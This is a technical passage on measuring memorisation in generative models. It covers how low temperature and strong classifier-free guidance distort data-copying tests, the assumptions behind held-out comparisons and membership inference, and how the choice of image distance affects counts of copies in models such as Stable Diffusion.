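Five repetitions per condition give only a rough idea of sensitivity, and copies made by a real model may be harder to detect than artificial ones. The model that Majhi and Bagchi set aside made 24 copies of 21 images, more than twice the number needed for detection in the experiment. Yet the small-distance overlap gave a borderline result, with a p-value of 0.02 using the random split and 0.055 using the test images. The model's copies may have been less exact than the artificial ones, or its other outputs may have produced more coincidental matches.

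### Low temperature and strong guidance

The Gaussian generator with a spread of 0.7 may seem artificial, but users often make real generators more concentrated on purpose, because typical outputs tend to look better. In language models, the usual way is to lower the temperature. A language model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each possible next token, and sampling at temperature $\tau$ replaces it with

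$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the token probabilities don't change. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Applying the same formula to a whole normal distribution with a spread of 1 gives a normal distribution with a spread of $\sqrt{\tau}$, so a spread of 0.7 corresponds to a temperature of 0.49. A generator that had learned the Gaussian data perfectly and copied nothing would therefore score about −9.8 on the data-copying test when sampled at a temperature of about 0.5. Language models apply temperature to one token at a time rather than to whole texts, but the general effect is probably similar.

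Image generators have a different control. Many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the user's prompt. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

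A strength $w$ of 1 means no guidance, and higher values push the image further towards the prompt. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), raising $w$ approximates sampling from a sharpened distribution, which makes images more faithful but less varied for the same prompt.

An experiment by Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, suggests how much this can affect the data-copying test. They sampled the same diffusion model, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, at guidance strengths of 1.5 and 4.0. A version of the data-copying score that averages over regions of the data changed from +34 to −43. The model's parameters were the same both times, so it could not have stored more of its training data. Its outputs, however, clearly became less varied. Among 100 images of the same class, the effective number of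 distinct images fell from about 14 to 6, compared with 16 for real photographs.

Stein and colleagues also tried swapping the training and generated images in the test, so that it compares how close training and held-out images are to the generated ones. This treats the two sets of real images alike, as relabelling does. The score then changed only from −3.3 to −5.2. In a two-dimensional example, a generator that produced only the centres of five clusters scored −16.1 on the original test and −0.9 on the modified one, while a generator that resampled its training data scored −25.3 and −16.7. Stein and colleagues caution that even the modified score did not correlate well with the number of copies they found in real models.

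Earlier results on GANs can be reinterpreted in a similar way. Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN, which turns lists of random numbers into images. Its users can redraw any number beyond a chosen limit, which makes the images better but less varied, much as a low temperature does. The region-averaged score stayed well below 0 until the limit was close to its loosest setting. They concluded that the model put too much probability near its training images. They may be right, but a generator that favoured typical images without copying any could produce the same pattern.

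Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, also took unusually small distances to the training set as a sign that BigGAN had memorised its data. But they observed that images nearer to the training set generally looked better, at least until the distance became quite small. One would expect this if distance partly measures how typical and realistic an image is.

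Guidance can also cause real copying, so a low score under strong guidance is not always a false alarm. Memon, Togelius and Mitsufuji (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, argue that applying guidance too early can steer a diffusion model towards a memorised image, and they reduced copying by delaying it. Copying does not always increase with guidance strength, however. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), a model that generates three-dimensional objects copied most at a guidance strength of 3 and less at strengths of 5 and above.

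Low temperature can increase copying too. Suppose a language model has partly memorised a 50-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.6 and the two alternatives 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it would produce the whole passage about once in 120 billion attempts. At 0.5, it would do so about once in 210,000 attempts.

The comparison between guidance and a shrunken Gaussian is also only approximate. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) shows that guidance makes outputs overshoot the target distribution and reduces their variety, but both effects disappear when the data have enough dimensions. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a one-dimensional analysis in which strong guidance moves outputs to the edge of the distribution rather than its centre. One would therefore have to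 measure how closely a particular image model resembles the Gaussian example.

These results suggest a different way to test generators used at low temperature or with strong guidance, although this is an inference, since none of these studies applied relabelling across a range of such settings. The evaluator should sample the generator at the settings its users will choose, because the amount of copying depends on them. A small DCR or a negative data-copying score would not be enough to conclude that the generator copies, because typical outputs come closer to both training and held-out records. It would be better evidence if the outputs included more near-duplicates of training records than of held-out records, by a larger margin than relabelling produces, since copying favours only the training records.

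## What the comparison assumes about the data

Relabelling requires no assumptions about the generator, but any comparison with held-out records depends on assumptions about the data. The comparison works best when typical distances are similar throughout the data, no held-out record has a near-duplicate in the training set, both sets come from the same source and period, and few distances are tied. Real datasets often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

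### Dense and sparse regions

Real records are usually closer together in some regions of the data than in others. Suppose half the records in a table describe routine cases, typically 0.1 from their nearest neighbour, and half describe unusual cases, typically 10 from theirs. A new routine record that copies nothing will have a DCR of about 0.1, while a slightly altered copy of an unusual record may have a DCR of 1. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag the routine record and miss the altered copy. Uneven density can therefore produce both false alarms and misses.

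A held-out set does not solve this if the test pools all regions. Suppose a generator outputs only altered copies in the unusual half of the data, at a distance of 1 from the training set, and its routine outputs are too spread out, at 0.2 instead of 0.1. Both kinds of output are nearer to the training set than held-out unusual records and further from it than held-out routine records. If every generated record is paired with every held-out record, the generated one is therefore further away in exactly half of the pairs, as if there were no copying.

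To address this, Meehan and colleagues divide the training set into cells of nearby records, using a standard clustering method (k-means), and calculate the data-copying score in each cell. For a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, they found a score of −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another. Their summary score averages the cells, weighted by each cell's share of the held-out records, so opposite errors can cancel out again. In the earlier example, the two cells would have scores of equal size and opposite sign. Looking at the cells individually is safer, but about one cell in 20 will fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance.

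The regional test also needs many held-out records, because its normal approximation is reasonable only with about 20 or more per cell. For BigGAN, Meehan and colleagues had 50 held-out images per class, enough for only three cells. The two cells they show as examples of copying scored −1.46 and −1.00. Chance alone would produce scores that low about 7% and 16% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a case in which dividing the data into cells helps only a little. The training set was 2,000 two-dimensional points in two interlocking crescents (the "halfmoons" dataset). The generator copied 20 of these points, moving each copy by at most 0.02. It drew its other outputs from the real distribution and moved them by up to 0.25. This left them further from the training set than held-out points, which offset the copies in a global test. The table shows which methods found significant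 copying, with the regional test judged by its worst cell.

| Method | Perfect generator | 10% copies | 20% copies | 30% copies | 40% copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global test | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5 cells | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 10 cells | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 20 cells | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Point-by-point method | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even with 20 cells, each cell contains about 100 training points on average, of which the generator copies about one.

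### Copying around a single record

The point-by-point method in the last row starts from a different definition of copying. Let $p(B)$ and $q(B)$ be the probabilities that a real record and a generated record fall inside a ball $B$. An output is a copy of a training record $x$ if some ball centred on $x$ contains the output and satisfies

$$q(B)\ge\lambda\,p(B)\quad\text{and}\quad p(B)\le\gamma.$$

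In the halfmoons experiment, $\lambda$ was 20 and $\gamma$ was 0.00025. Copying therefore meant that the generator produced records in a ball at least 20 times as often as they occur in reality, and that the ball held at most 1 in 4,000 real records. Poor outputs elsewhere cannot cancel out copying under this definition, because each ball has its own baseline.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues estimate the share of copies by drawing a very large sample of outputs and finding the largest ball around each training record that meets both conditions. They then draw fresh outputs and count how many fall inside any of these balls. The method needs no held-out set, but it does need an estimate of $p(B)$ for very small balls. With 2,000 training records, a ball that holds 1 in 4,000 real records contains half a training record on average, so counting the training records inside it does not give a usable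 estimate.

They therefore count the records in a larger ball and scale the result down, assuming that the probability in a small ball is proportional to a fixed power of its radius. If the power is 2, a ball a tenth as wide holds a hundredth as much probability. Under this assumption, they prove that, given enough training records, the estimate is close to the true share of copies with high probability. They also prove that some smoothness assumption is necessary, because for any detection method and any number of records, there is a distribution so irregular that the method needs more. The number of records needed depends on how smooth the real distribution is, which an evaluator usually doesn't know.

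Duplicates violate the assumption. If the same picture occurs many times in the real data, shrinking the ball around it does not remove the probability at its centre. Scaling down can then make $p(B)$ too small, and a generator that produces the picture only as often as it really occurs may be classified as a copier. This would be a false alarm under this definition, even though the generator would still be reproducing the picture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the method can also miss copies, such as those from a generator that applies a colour filter to its training images, because the outputs would be far from the originals in pixel values.

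### Ratios and authenticity scores

Simpler remedies adjust each distance to its surroundings. The ratio of the nearest to the second-nearest distance does this because both distances shrink in a crowded region. According to Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, researchers often count a generated image as memorised if

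$$d(x,t_1)^2\le\tfrac13\,d(x,t_2)^2,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the nearest and second-nearest training images. The nearest image must then be no more than 0.58 times as far away as the second nearest.

The rule's false alarm rate depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose training records are scattered evenly around an output that copies nothing. Given the distance to the second-nearest record, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball of that radius around the output. In $k$ dimensions, the rule therefore flags the output with probability $(1/3)^{k/2}$, however crowded the region is. This is about 0.4% in ten dimensions but 33% in two, so the rule would be useless for a table with two numerical columns. An evaluator could discover this by testing the rule on held-out records. In very high dimensions, however, distances between records become similar, which makes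 the ratio harder to interpret.

The table shows how the rule misses copies of records that have near-duplicates. In the first three rows, the output is the same altered copy, at a distance of 1 from the original, and only the rest of the training set changes.

| Training set | Nearest distance | Second-nearest distance | Ratio of squares | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, other records far away | 1 | 20 | 0.0025 | Yes |
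| Original and a near-duplicate | 1 | 1.2 | 0.69 | No |
| Original and an exact duplicate | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Original and an exact duplicate, output unaltered | 0 | 0 | Undefined, but 0 ≤ 0 | Yes |

The rule misses any altered copy if the training data also contain a near-duplicate whose distance from the original is less than 0.73 times the copy's distance from the original. This follows from the triangle inequality. Gegenfurtner and colleagues call the rule meaningless when training points have duplicates, as they do in CIFAR-10.

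Comparing the nearest distance with the average distance to the 50 nearest records would help. In the second row, if the other 48 records are 20 away, the average is about 19.2 and the nearest distance is 5% of that average. This works unless near-duplicates make up a large share of the 50.

The authenticity score of Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, takes its local scale from the training record instead. If $t^*$ is the training record nearest to the output $x$, the rule classifies $x$ as a copy when

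$$d(x,t^*)\le\min_{t\ne t^*}d(t^*,t).$$

In other words, no other training record is closer to $t^*$ than the output is. The score is the share of outputs the rule does not flag.

Alaa and colleagues applied the authenticity score to a competition in which 16 teams generated artificial intensive-care data. The winning team had only added random noise to real patients' records, and its data scored among the least authentic. The score can therefore detect extensive copying, even in data that won a contest judged on usefulness.

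However, the score has no sensible zero point for copying. Alaa and colleagues assume that a new output will almost never meet the condition if the training set is large. But a larger training set shrinks both sides of the inequality together. If a perfect generator draws new records from a distribution that is even at small scales, the rule flags an output with probability

$$\frac{1}{2-I},$$

where $I$ is the share of a ball's volume that overlaps with an equal ball centred on its surface. This gives 67% in one dimension, 62% in two and 59% in three, falling towards 50% as the number of dimensions grows. A perfect generator would thus score between 0.33 and 0.5. Alaa and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 as meaning that 60% of patients may have had information exposed, yet a generator that copied nothing could get the same score.

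Results on real images are consistent with this. Stein and colleagues calculated the authenticity score and the region-averaged data-copying score for 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, then recalculated both after replacing the training images with test images that the generators had never seen. Neither score changed much, so both must mainly reflect something other than memorisation. Stein and colleagues suggest that the authenticity score mostly tracks image quality, which makes sense because better images lie closer to real ones, whether or not the generator trained on those.

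### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

If a held-out record has a near-duplicate in the training set, its distance to that set does not fairly measure coincidental closeness, and using it as a baseline can hide copying.

If 6% of held-out records have an exact duplicate in the training set, the 5th percentile of the held-out distances is 0. No distance can be lower, so every generator passes the usual DCR rule, even one that outputs only training records. The global data-copying test would detect that generator, but not one that copied 6% of the time and was otherwise perfect.

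The problem is worst for records with many duplicates, which generators are also most likely to reproduce. If a picture occurs ten times in a pool that is split in half at random, the held-out half has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one copy. Any output that matches the picture then matches both halves and provides no evidence of memorisation. Relabelling remains valid, so duplicates shared between the two sets cause misses rather than false alarms.

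False alarms arise when the original split keeps related records together but the relabelling separates them. Suppose a hospital assigns whole patients to one half or the other, and one patient has ten nearly identical visits. Without copying, a generator happens to produce ten outputs, each very close to a different one of these visits. There is a 50% chance that all ten visits are in the training half, but if the evaluator relabels visits individually, that chance will appear to be roughly 1 in 1,000. The evaluator should instead relabel whole patients, as the original split did.

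The same method works for near-duplicates in general. An evaluator can group them before splitting the data, keep each group on one side of the split and relabel whole groups. Deleting only the held-out records that have near-duplicates in the training set is riskier. The remaining held-out records will be unusually distinctive and further from the training set, which makes the generated records look too close to it.

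Searching text thoroughly for near-duplicates is a large task. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in their candidate documents. They replaced 156 candidates but could not rule out shorter or paraphrased overlaps. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, define a text as unseen only if the training data contain nothing within a chosen distance of it.

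### Held-out records from another time or source

A random split makes training and held-out records exchangeable, meaning that swapping the "training" and "held-out" labels would not change any probabilities. Held-out records collected later or elsewhere are usually not exchangeable. They tend to lie further from the training set, so outputs look suspiciously close by comparison even when the generator has copied nothing.

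For example, suppose that a fifth of the records in a held-out set collected later concern events that happened after training, and that these records are further from the training set than any output. Even a perfect generator's output would then be further from the training set than the held-out record in only 40% of pairs. With 1,000 generated and 1,000 held-out records, the expected data-copying score is −7.7. Relabelling the records does not correct this, because the true labels were never random. Copying could also go undetected if the held-out records were unusually typical, for instance because someone had cleaned them more carefully.

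Models trained on web-scale data rarely come with a random split. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders therefore cannot use ordinary membership inference to prove that a model trained on a record. A convincing proof needs a known false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag a model that had not trained on the record. Estimating that rate directly would mean retraining the model without the record, usually without knowing what else was in the training data. The objection also applies to DCR, which needs the same kind of baseline.

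Zhang, Das and colleagues consider three substitutes for retraining:

- **Later records** differ in topic and style, so a model may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to training.
- **Records from just before and just after the training cutoff** are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source much earlier. In that case, even the "before" records were never in the training data and the test has nothing to find.
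- **Unpublished drafts** differ in quality from the final text, and publication itself changes the rest of the web.

To illustrate the last point, they imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still find the text with "Harry Potter" more likely than the same text with "Leo Osborne", because many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novels.

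Randomisation before publication solves the problem. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. A test that requires the model to rank the true number among the 1,000 most likely of the billion possible ones has a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. No one else is likely to quote the number, so publication should not affect other training data. A random watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, works similarly. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept as evidence the extraction of long passages that a model would almost never produce by chance. This evidence is the closest to a distance test and requires no random split, but someone still has to show that chance is an unlikely explanation.

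### Replies to the argument

Cooper and colleagues try to supply that evidence with matched controls, texts that resemble the candidate in source, format and length but were not in the training data. They score the candidate $s$ and $N$ controls in the same way, for example by how likely the model is to reproduce each text, and calculate

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}.$$

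A candidate that ranks ahead of all 99 controls gets a p-value of 0.01. If the candidate's score would be exchangeable with the controls' scores had the model not trained on the candidate, the probability of a false claim at the 5% level is at most 5%.

A match has to be long to be good evidence of memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict a short stretch of text it has not seen. Cooper and colleagues gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model completed the next ten tokens word for word for 7.54% of training passages, and about 24% as often for matched passages it had not seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions therefore reflected predictable text rather than memorisation.

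The reply only partly answers Zhang, Das and colleagues. Its guarantee concerns a randomly drawn unseen text, not a particular text on which the model might behave oddly for some other reason. The guarantee also depends on how well the controls match the text being tested. For Wikipedia, the natural controls are entries written after the cutoff, the kind of later data that Zhang, Das and colleagues distrust. If later entries are harder to predict, the threshold will be too low. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching can only be a best effort. A modest mismatch probably matters little when a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage, but it could easily change the result in a borderline case. Famous texts are a particular problem because it's hard to find equally famous ones that were not in the training data.

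Someone who tests 10,000 unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 1% will wrongly identify about 100 of them as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) instead limit the expected share of errors among all the records identified. The first method compares each record with known non-members, so it still needs suitable ones.

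Banaei and colleagues used real randomisation when they repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, with 7,814 additional documents. Each document had a partner of similar source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two to include. The comparison model came from the developer's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced sections.

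Training a model one time on a paper from the research archive arXiv raised the probability of the paper's tokens by about 2.3% more than for its held-out partner. But arXiv papers left out of training also became more likely, by about 4.3% per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Without matched partners, an evaluator could easily have mistaken this general effect for memorisation of particular papers. The same mistake is possible in a distance test if the held-out records come from a different source than the training records.

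Even with randomisation and a nearly ideal comparison model, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 16.5%, for much the same reason that testing region by region helps a distance test. Training on a whole collection was much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. These tests used the model's probabilities, not distances between outputs and records, so they do not show how many documents a distance test would need. The results still suggest that developers who want to check for memorisation should set aside a random sample before training, because they cannot recreate one afterwards.

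### Ties in categorical data

In a table with ten categorical columns, the number of mismatches between two records can take only 11 values, so many distances are tied. These ties can cause false alarms or misses in the data-copying test, depending on how the software handles them.

If a table has so few columns that every generated and held-out record exactly matches some training record, all distances are 0. Software that counts only pairs in which the generated record is strictly further away counts none, and with 1,000 records of each kind the score is about −39. Counting each tie as half gives the correct score of 0, but the usual formula then overstates how much the score varies by chance. If 90% of all distances are 0 and the rest are all different, a score that should be −3 comes out as about −1.6, and the test may fail to detect real copying.

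The share of outputs nearest to a training record has a similar weakness. When an output is equally close to a training record and a held-out record, assigning it to the training set creates false alarms, and assigning it to the held-out set hides copying. The authenticity rule flags every output that exactly matches a duplicated training record, because both distances are zero and the rule counts ties. It does this even if the record is a common combination such as "female, non-smoker". With a strict inequality, the rule would never flag copies of duplicated records.

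The distance function also affects the number of ties. In *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms*, Du and Li (2025) treat any categorical mismatch as an infinite distance when they compare whole distributions. If an evaluator did the same for DCR, all outputs with a new combination of categories would be tied at infinity, including one that copied all its other columns from a real person.

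Relabelling and matched controls are safer, because counting ties against the claim of memorisation can only make these tests more cautious, though it also makes them miss copies. In the Wikipedia experiment, a passage scored 1 if the model reproduced its ending and 0 if it didn't. The model reproduced about 1.8% of the unseen endings, so at a target false-positive rate of 1% the threshold would have been 1. No passage can score above 1, so the test could not have identified any memorised passage. Scoring each passage by the probability the model gives its ending would break most of these ties.

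## Choosing a distance for images

Relabelling gives a valid test with any distance function, but the test can only detect copies that are close to their originals under that function. The simplest distance function for images compares pixel values. It is unreliable because a copy can be far from its original and unrelated images can be close together.

### Shifted copies and blue skies

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The usual pixel distance between two images $a$ and $b$ with $D$ values each is the root mean square difference,

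$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

which also lies between 0 and 1. Take an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and shift it sideways by one pixel. Every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel black, so the distance between the image and its shifted copy is 1, the largest possible. A blank grey image is only 0.5 away from either of them.

Photographs are a less extreme case because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but small shifts still matter. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) cut a window of 28 by 28 pixels from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and moved it diagonally by one to four pixels. The shifted images looked almost the same, but in one example a shift of two pixels made a different training image the nearest neighbour. Such switches become more likely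 as the training set grows, because more unrelated images could happen to be closer. A generator that stored slightly shifted training images would therefore easily pass a nearest-neighbour test.

Plain images cause the opposite problem. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated about a million images with 16 diffusion models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, and looked for training images within a pixel distance of 0.05. Nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as close to many other pictures of skies. A real copy was 0.07 from its original, so any fixed cut-off that flags the copy also flags the sky, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 from the copy.

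### What each distance treats as a copy

To separate the two cases, Nasr and colleagues divided each distance by a local average. If $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the $n$ training images nearest to the output $x$, the normalised distance to a training image $t$ is

$$\ell(x,t)=\frac{d(x,t)}{\alpha\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d(x,t_i)},$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ and $n=50$. The sky scores about 2, because its nearest neighbour is no closer than the other 49. The copy scores about 0.7 if its neighbours are 0.2 away on average. An output therefore counts as a copy if it is unusually close to one training image compared with others like it. The calculation still uses pixels, so it does not help with shifted copies.

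Many outputs of the image generator Stable Diffusion were close in pixels only because they shared a grey background. For larger images, Nasr and colleagues therefore used a tile distance. They divided each image into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between corresponding tiles, and kept the largest. Suppose two product photographs differ in only one tile, by 0.4. The distance over the whole image is $0.4/\sqrt{16}=0.1$, but the tile distance is 0.4. Two images are close by this measure only if every part matches, so it would miss a copied face in a new scene.

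Copy-detection embeddings are meant to handle shifts, crops and similar edits. The one memorisation researchers use most is SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They built it to help photo-sharing platforms recognise images that moderators had already reviewed. During training, a neural network receives two altered versions of each image and learns to give them similar embeddings, and to give different images dissimilar ones. The alterations include flips, crops, rotation, blur, colour changes, compression, added text and emoji, and pasting part of one image into another.

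Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source. Two tourists' photographs of the same building are therefore not copies, however similar they look. SSCD similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and usually close to 0 for unrelated images. Its designers intended a threshold on this score to produce a shortlist for a more detailed comparison, but studies of memorisation often use the threshold alone to make the final decision.

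A copied object in an otherwise new image is harder to detect. Suppose a generator takes a car from one training photograph and a tree from another. By the triangle inequality, the output can be very close to both photographs only if they are close to each other, and they may have nothing in common. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, therefore also tried splitting each embedding into chunks, comparing corresponding chunks and keeping the best match. This method can detect copying from a single matching chunk, whereas the tile distance requires all parts of the image to match.

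They counted an image as a replication if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that was identical to one in a training image apart from minor edits. They then compared ten image networks on ten collections. When they pasted an object or background from one photograph into another, SSCD was the best at finding the source, with an average precision of 67 out of 100 on one collection. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored 20. For finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark, CLIP scored 69 and SSCD 46. A network that is good at recognising what a picture shows may therefore not be good at finding the image its pixels were copied from.

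### Early counts from large diffusion models

Somepalli and colleagues generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, using random captions from its training data. About 170 (1.88%) had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying among these. In some, only the background came from the training data. Prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

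This count is probably too low, because Somepalli and colleagues could search only 12 million training images, less than 0.6% of the total. They showed that the model also reproduces Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was not among those 12 million. None of the 9,000 outputs matched the image its caption came from, so a search limited to those source images would have found no matches.

The 0.5 threshold also doesn't necessarily apply to other models. For a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, similarity scores exceeded 0.5 in some classes but never 0.65, and the researchers found no exact copies among the highest-scoring images they inspected. The highest-scoring classes included theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas, whose real photographs resemble one another anyway.

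To find copies of whole images, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. Different random starting points should normally lead to different pictures, so they treated a caption as suspicious if at least ten of its outputs were nearly identical by the tile distance. They then compared the suspicious outputs with the training images. For 94 images, the pixel distance was at most 0.15. They also checked the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by hand and found near-copies that the cut-off had missed, which raised the total to 109.

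The same procedure recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated training images from Google's Imagen. On CIFAR-10, the normalised distance identified 1,280 different training images among the million outputs, about 2.5% of the dataset.

The two results for Stable Diffusion are counts of different things. Nasr and colleagues counted training images that the model reproduced almost entirely, and found 109 out of 350,000, or only 0.03%. Somepalli and colleagues counted outputs that shared at least some content with a training image. We can therefore infer little from the difference about how much the model memorised.

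Stein and colleagues applied a version of the normalised distance to 100,000 images from each of 41 generators. This version compares an output's distance to its nearest training image with that training image's distances to its own neighbours. They found clear copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models, but no conclusive pixel-level copies from models trained on three collections of larger images. They had to adjust the number of neighbours and the cut-off by hand, because no default worked for all the models and datasets. They still recommend the method for finding copies, but not for comparing models. This seems right, because a difference between two models' copy rates could come from the settings chosen for each.

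### When two embeddings disagree

Embeddings have the same problem, because the choice of network can determine the result. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* trained one generator on 50,000 three-dimensional objects and another on a single picture of each object, using the same captions for both. It then used different distances to calculate data-copying scores, where negative values can indicate copying.

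| Generator | DINOv2 embedding | SSCD embedding | Light Field Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | +8.58 | −8.71 | Not applicable |
| 3D shapes | +15.70 | +2.49 | −5.60 |

The pictures seem copied when measured with SSCD but unusually original when measured with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. For the shapes, both image networks gave positive scores, but Light Field Distance, which compares an object's silhouettes from ten viewpoints, gave a negative one.

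On 133 shapes from generators that mostly copied, Light Field Distance found the visually matching training shape more often than six other distances did, which gave the researchers reason to trust it for shapes. By this measure, older generators trained on small collections produced near-exact replicas, while recent ones trained on larger collections copied much less. A similar check against human judgement would be useful for any new kind of data.

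Even different layers of one network give different results. In *Embedding Space Selection for Detecting Memorization and Fingerprinting in Generative Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2024) calculated the region-averaged data-copying score from successive layers of vision transformers, a common type of image network. For the same generated images, later layers consistently indicated less copying of CIFAR-10. To find out why, they treated altered training images as a generator's output. Rotating the images or lowering their resolution mainly affected the scores from early layers. Replacing the background but keeping the main object lowered the last layer's score relative to the others. This suggests that early layers respond more to colours and simple patterns, and later layers more to what the picture shows.

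Different distance measures can also select different training images as the closest to an output. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation (2026)* gives an example in which three traditional measures, based mainly on texture, matching key points and brightness, each selected a different image. SSCD found a plausible match, but its three highest scores were 0.386, 0.352 and 0.342, so a threshold would not clearly separate the best match from the next two.

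Videos also contain motion, but according to *VidLeaks (2026)*, pixel-level motion is an unreliable sign of memorisation because video models learn random motion textures rather than exact trajectories. The paper instead generates several videos from the same caption and uses image embeddings to measure how consistently the scene develops. Results were more consistent for videos in the training set. This is evidence of membership leakage, but it does not show how many videos were copied.

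### Counts from newer image models

Recent studies have found both extensive copying and very little, depending partly on how they searched for it. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models (2025)* reports near-identical copies of 698 training images from VAR-d30, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Two other such models yielded fewer. The attack gave the model the beginning of a training image's token sequence and let it complete the rest, so the count measures what the model can reproduce with help, not how often it copies in ordinary use.

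Researchers assembled a standard set of 500 prompts that had triggered copying in earlier Stable Diffusion models. Stable Diffusion 3 seems to copy much less than those models on this set. *You Don't Need All That Attention (2026)* found that 39 of the prompts produced an SSCD similarity above 0.3, and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads (2026)* found 32. But a new model may have memorised different images, which these prompts would not reveal.

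The thresholds also vary between studies. *How Diffusion Models Memorize (2025)* counts a prompt as memorised if any of its 20 outputs has an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the paired training image. The reported memorisation rate depends on the number of outputs as well as the threshold, because an occasional copy is more likely to appear among 20 outputs than in one. Readers need both numbers to interpret it.

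### An audit with an error rate

Majhi and Bagchi tried to replace such thresholds with a test that has a known error rate. They used MemBench, a collection of prompts that make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce particular training images. Its creators had confirmed these reproductions by reverse image search. Only 61 of the training images were still available online, and Majhi and Bagchi generated one image from each of the 1,826 prompts for those 61.

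Only 39 of the 1,826 outputs (2.1%) were pixel-level copies by the cut-off that Majhi and Bagchi used for CIFAR-10, and those 39 copied just five images. Most of the other outputs copied an image's layout but not its pixels. A pixel-level count would therefore have missed most of the memorisation in a collection made up entirely of known cases.

SSCD can detect copied layouts, but the near-duplicate methods that worked well with pixels do not work with it. Unrelated images are all about equally far apart in SSCD, so there is no clear gap between near-duplicates and ordinary neighbours. Relabelling in SSCD gave a p-value of 0.89 with the small-distance overlap but 0.0005 with the nearest-neighbour fraction on the same images, so the choice of statistic depends on the distance.

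For each of the 61 images, Majhi and Bagchi calculated the median SSCD similarity between the original and the outputs from its prompts. They then had to decide how high this median would be without memorisation. They tested one method, ranking the original among random images by similarity to the outputs, on 2,365 control images that the model had not memorised. With one output per caption, this method wrongly identified 596 of them as memorised.

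A caption describes its own image, so if the caption is "red bicycle against a brick wall", the output will look more like the original photograph than like a random one, even if the model has never seen that photograph. The right comparison is therefore with the similarity between outputs from other captions and those captions' own images. Across the controls, the median similarity between an output and its caption's image was 0.052, and Majhi and Bagchi judged the candidates against such values.

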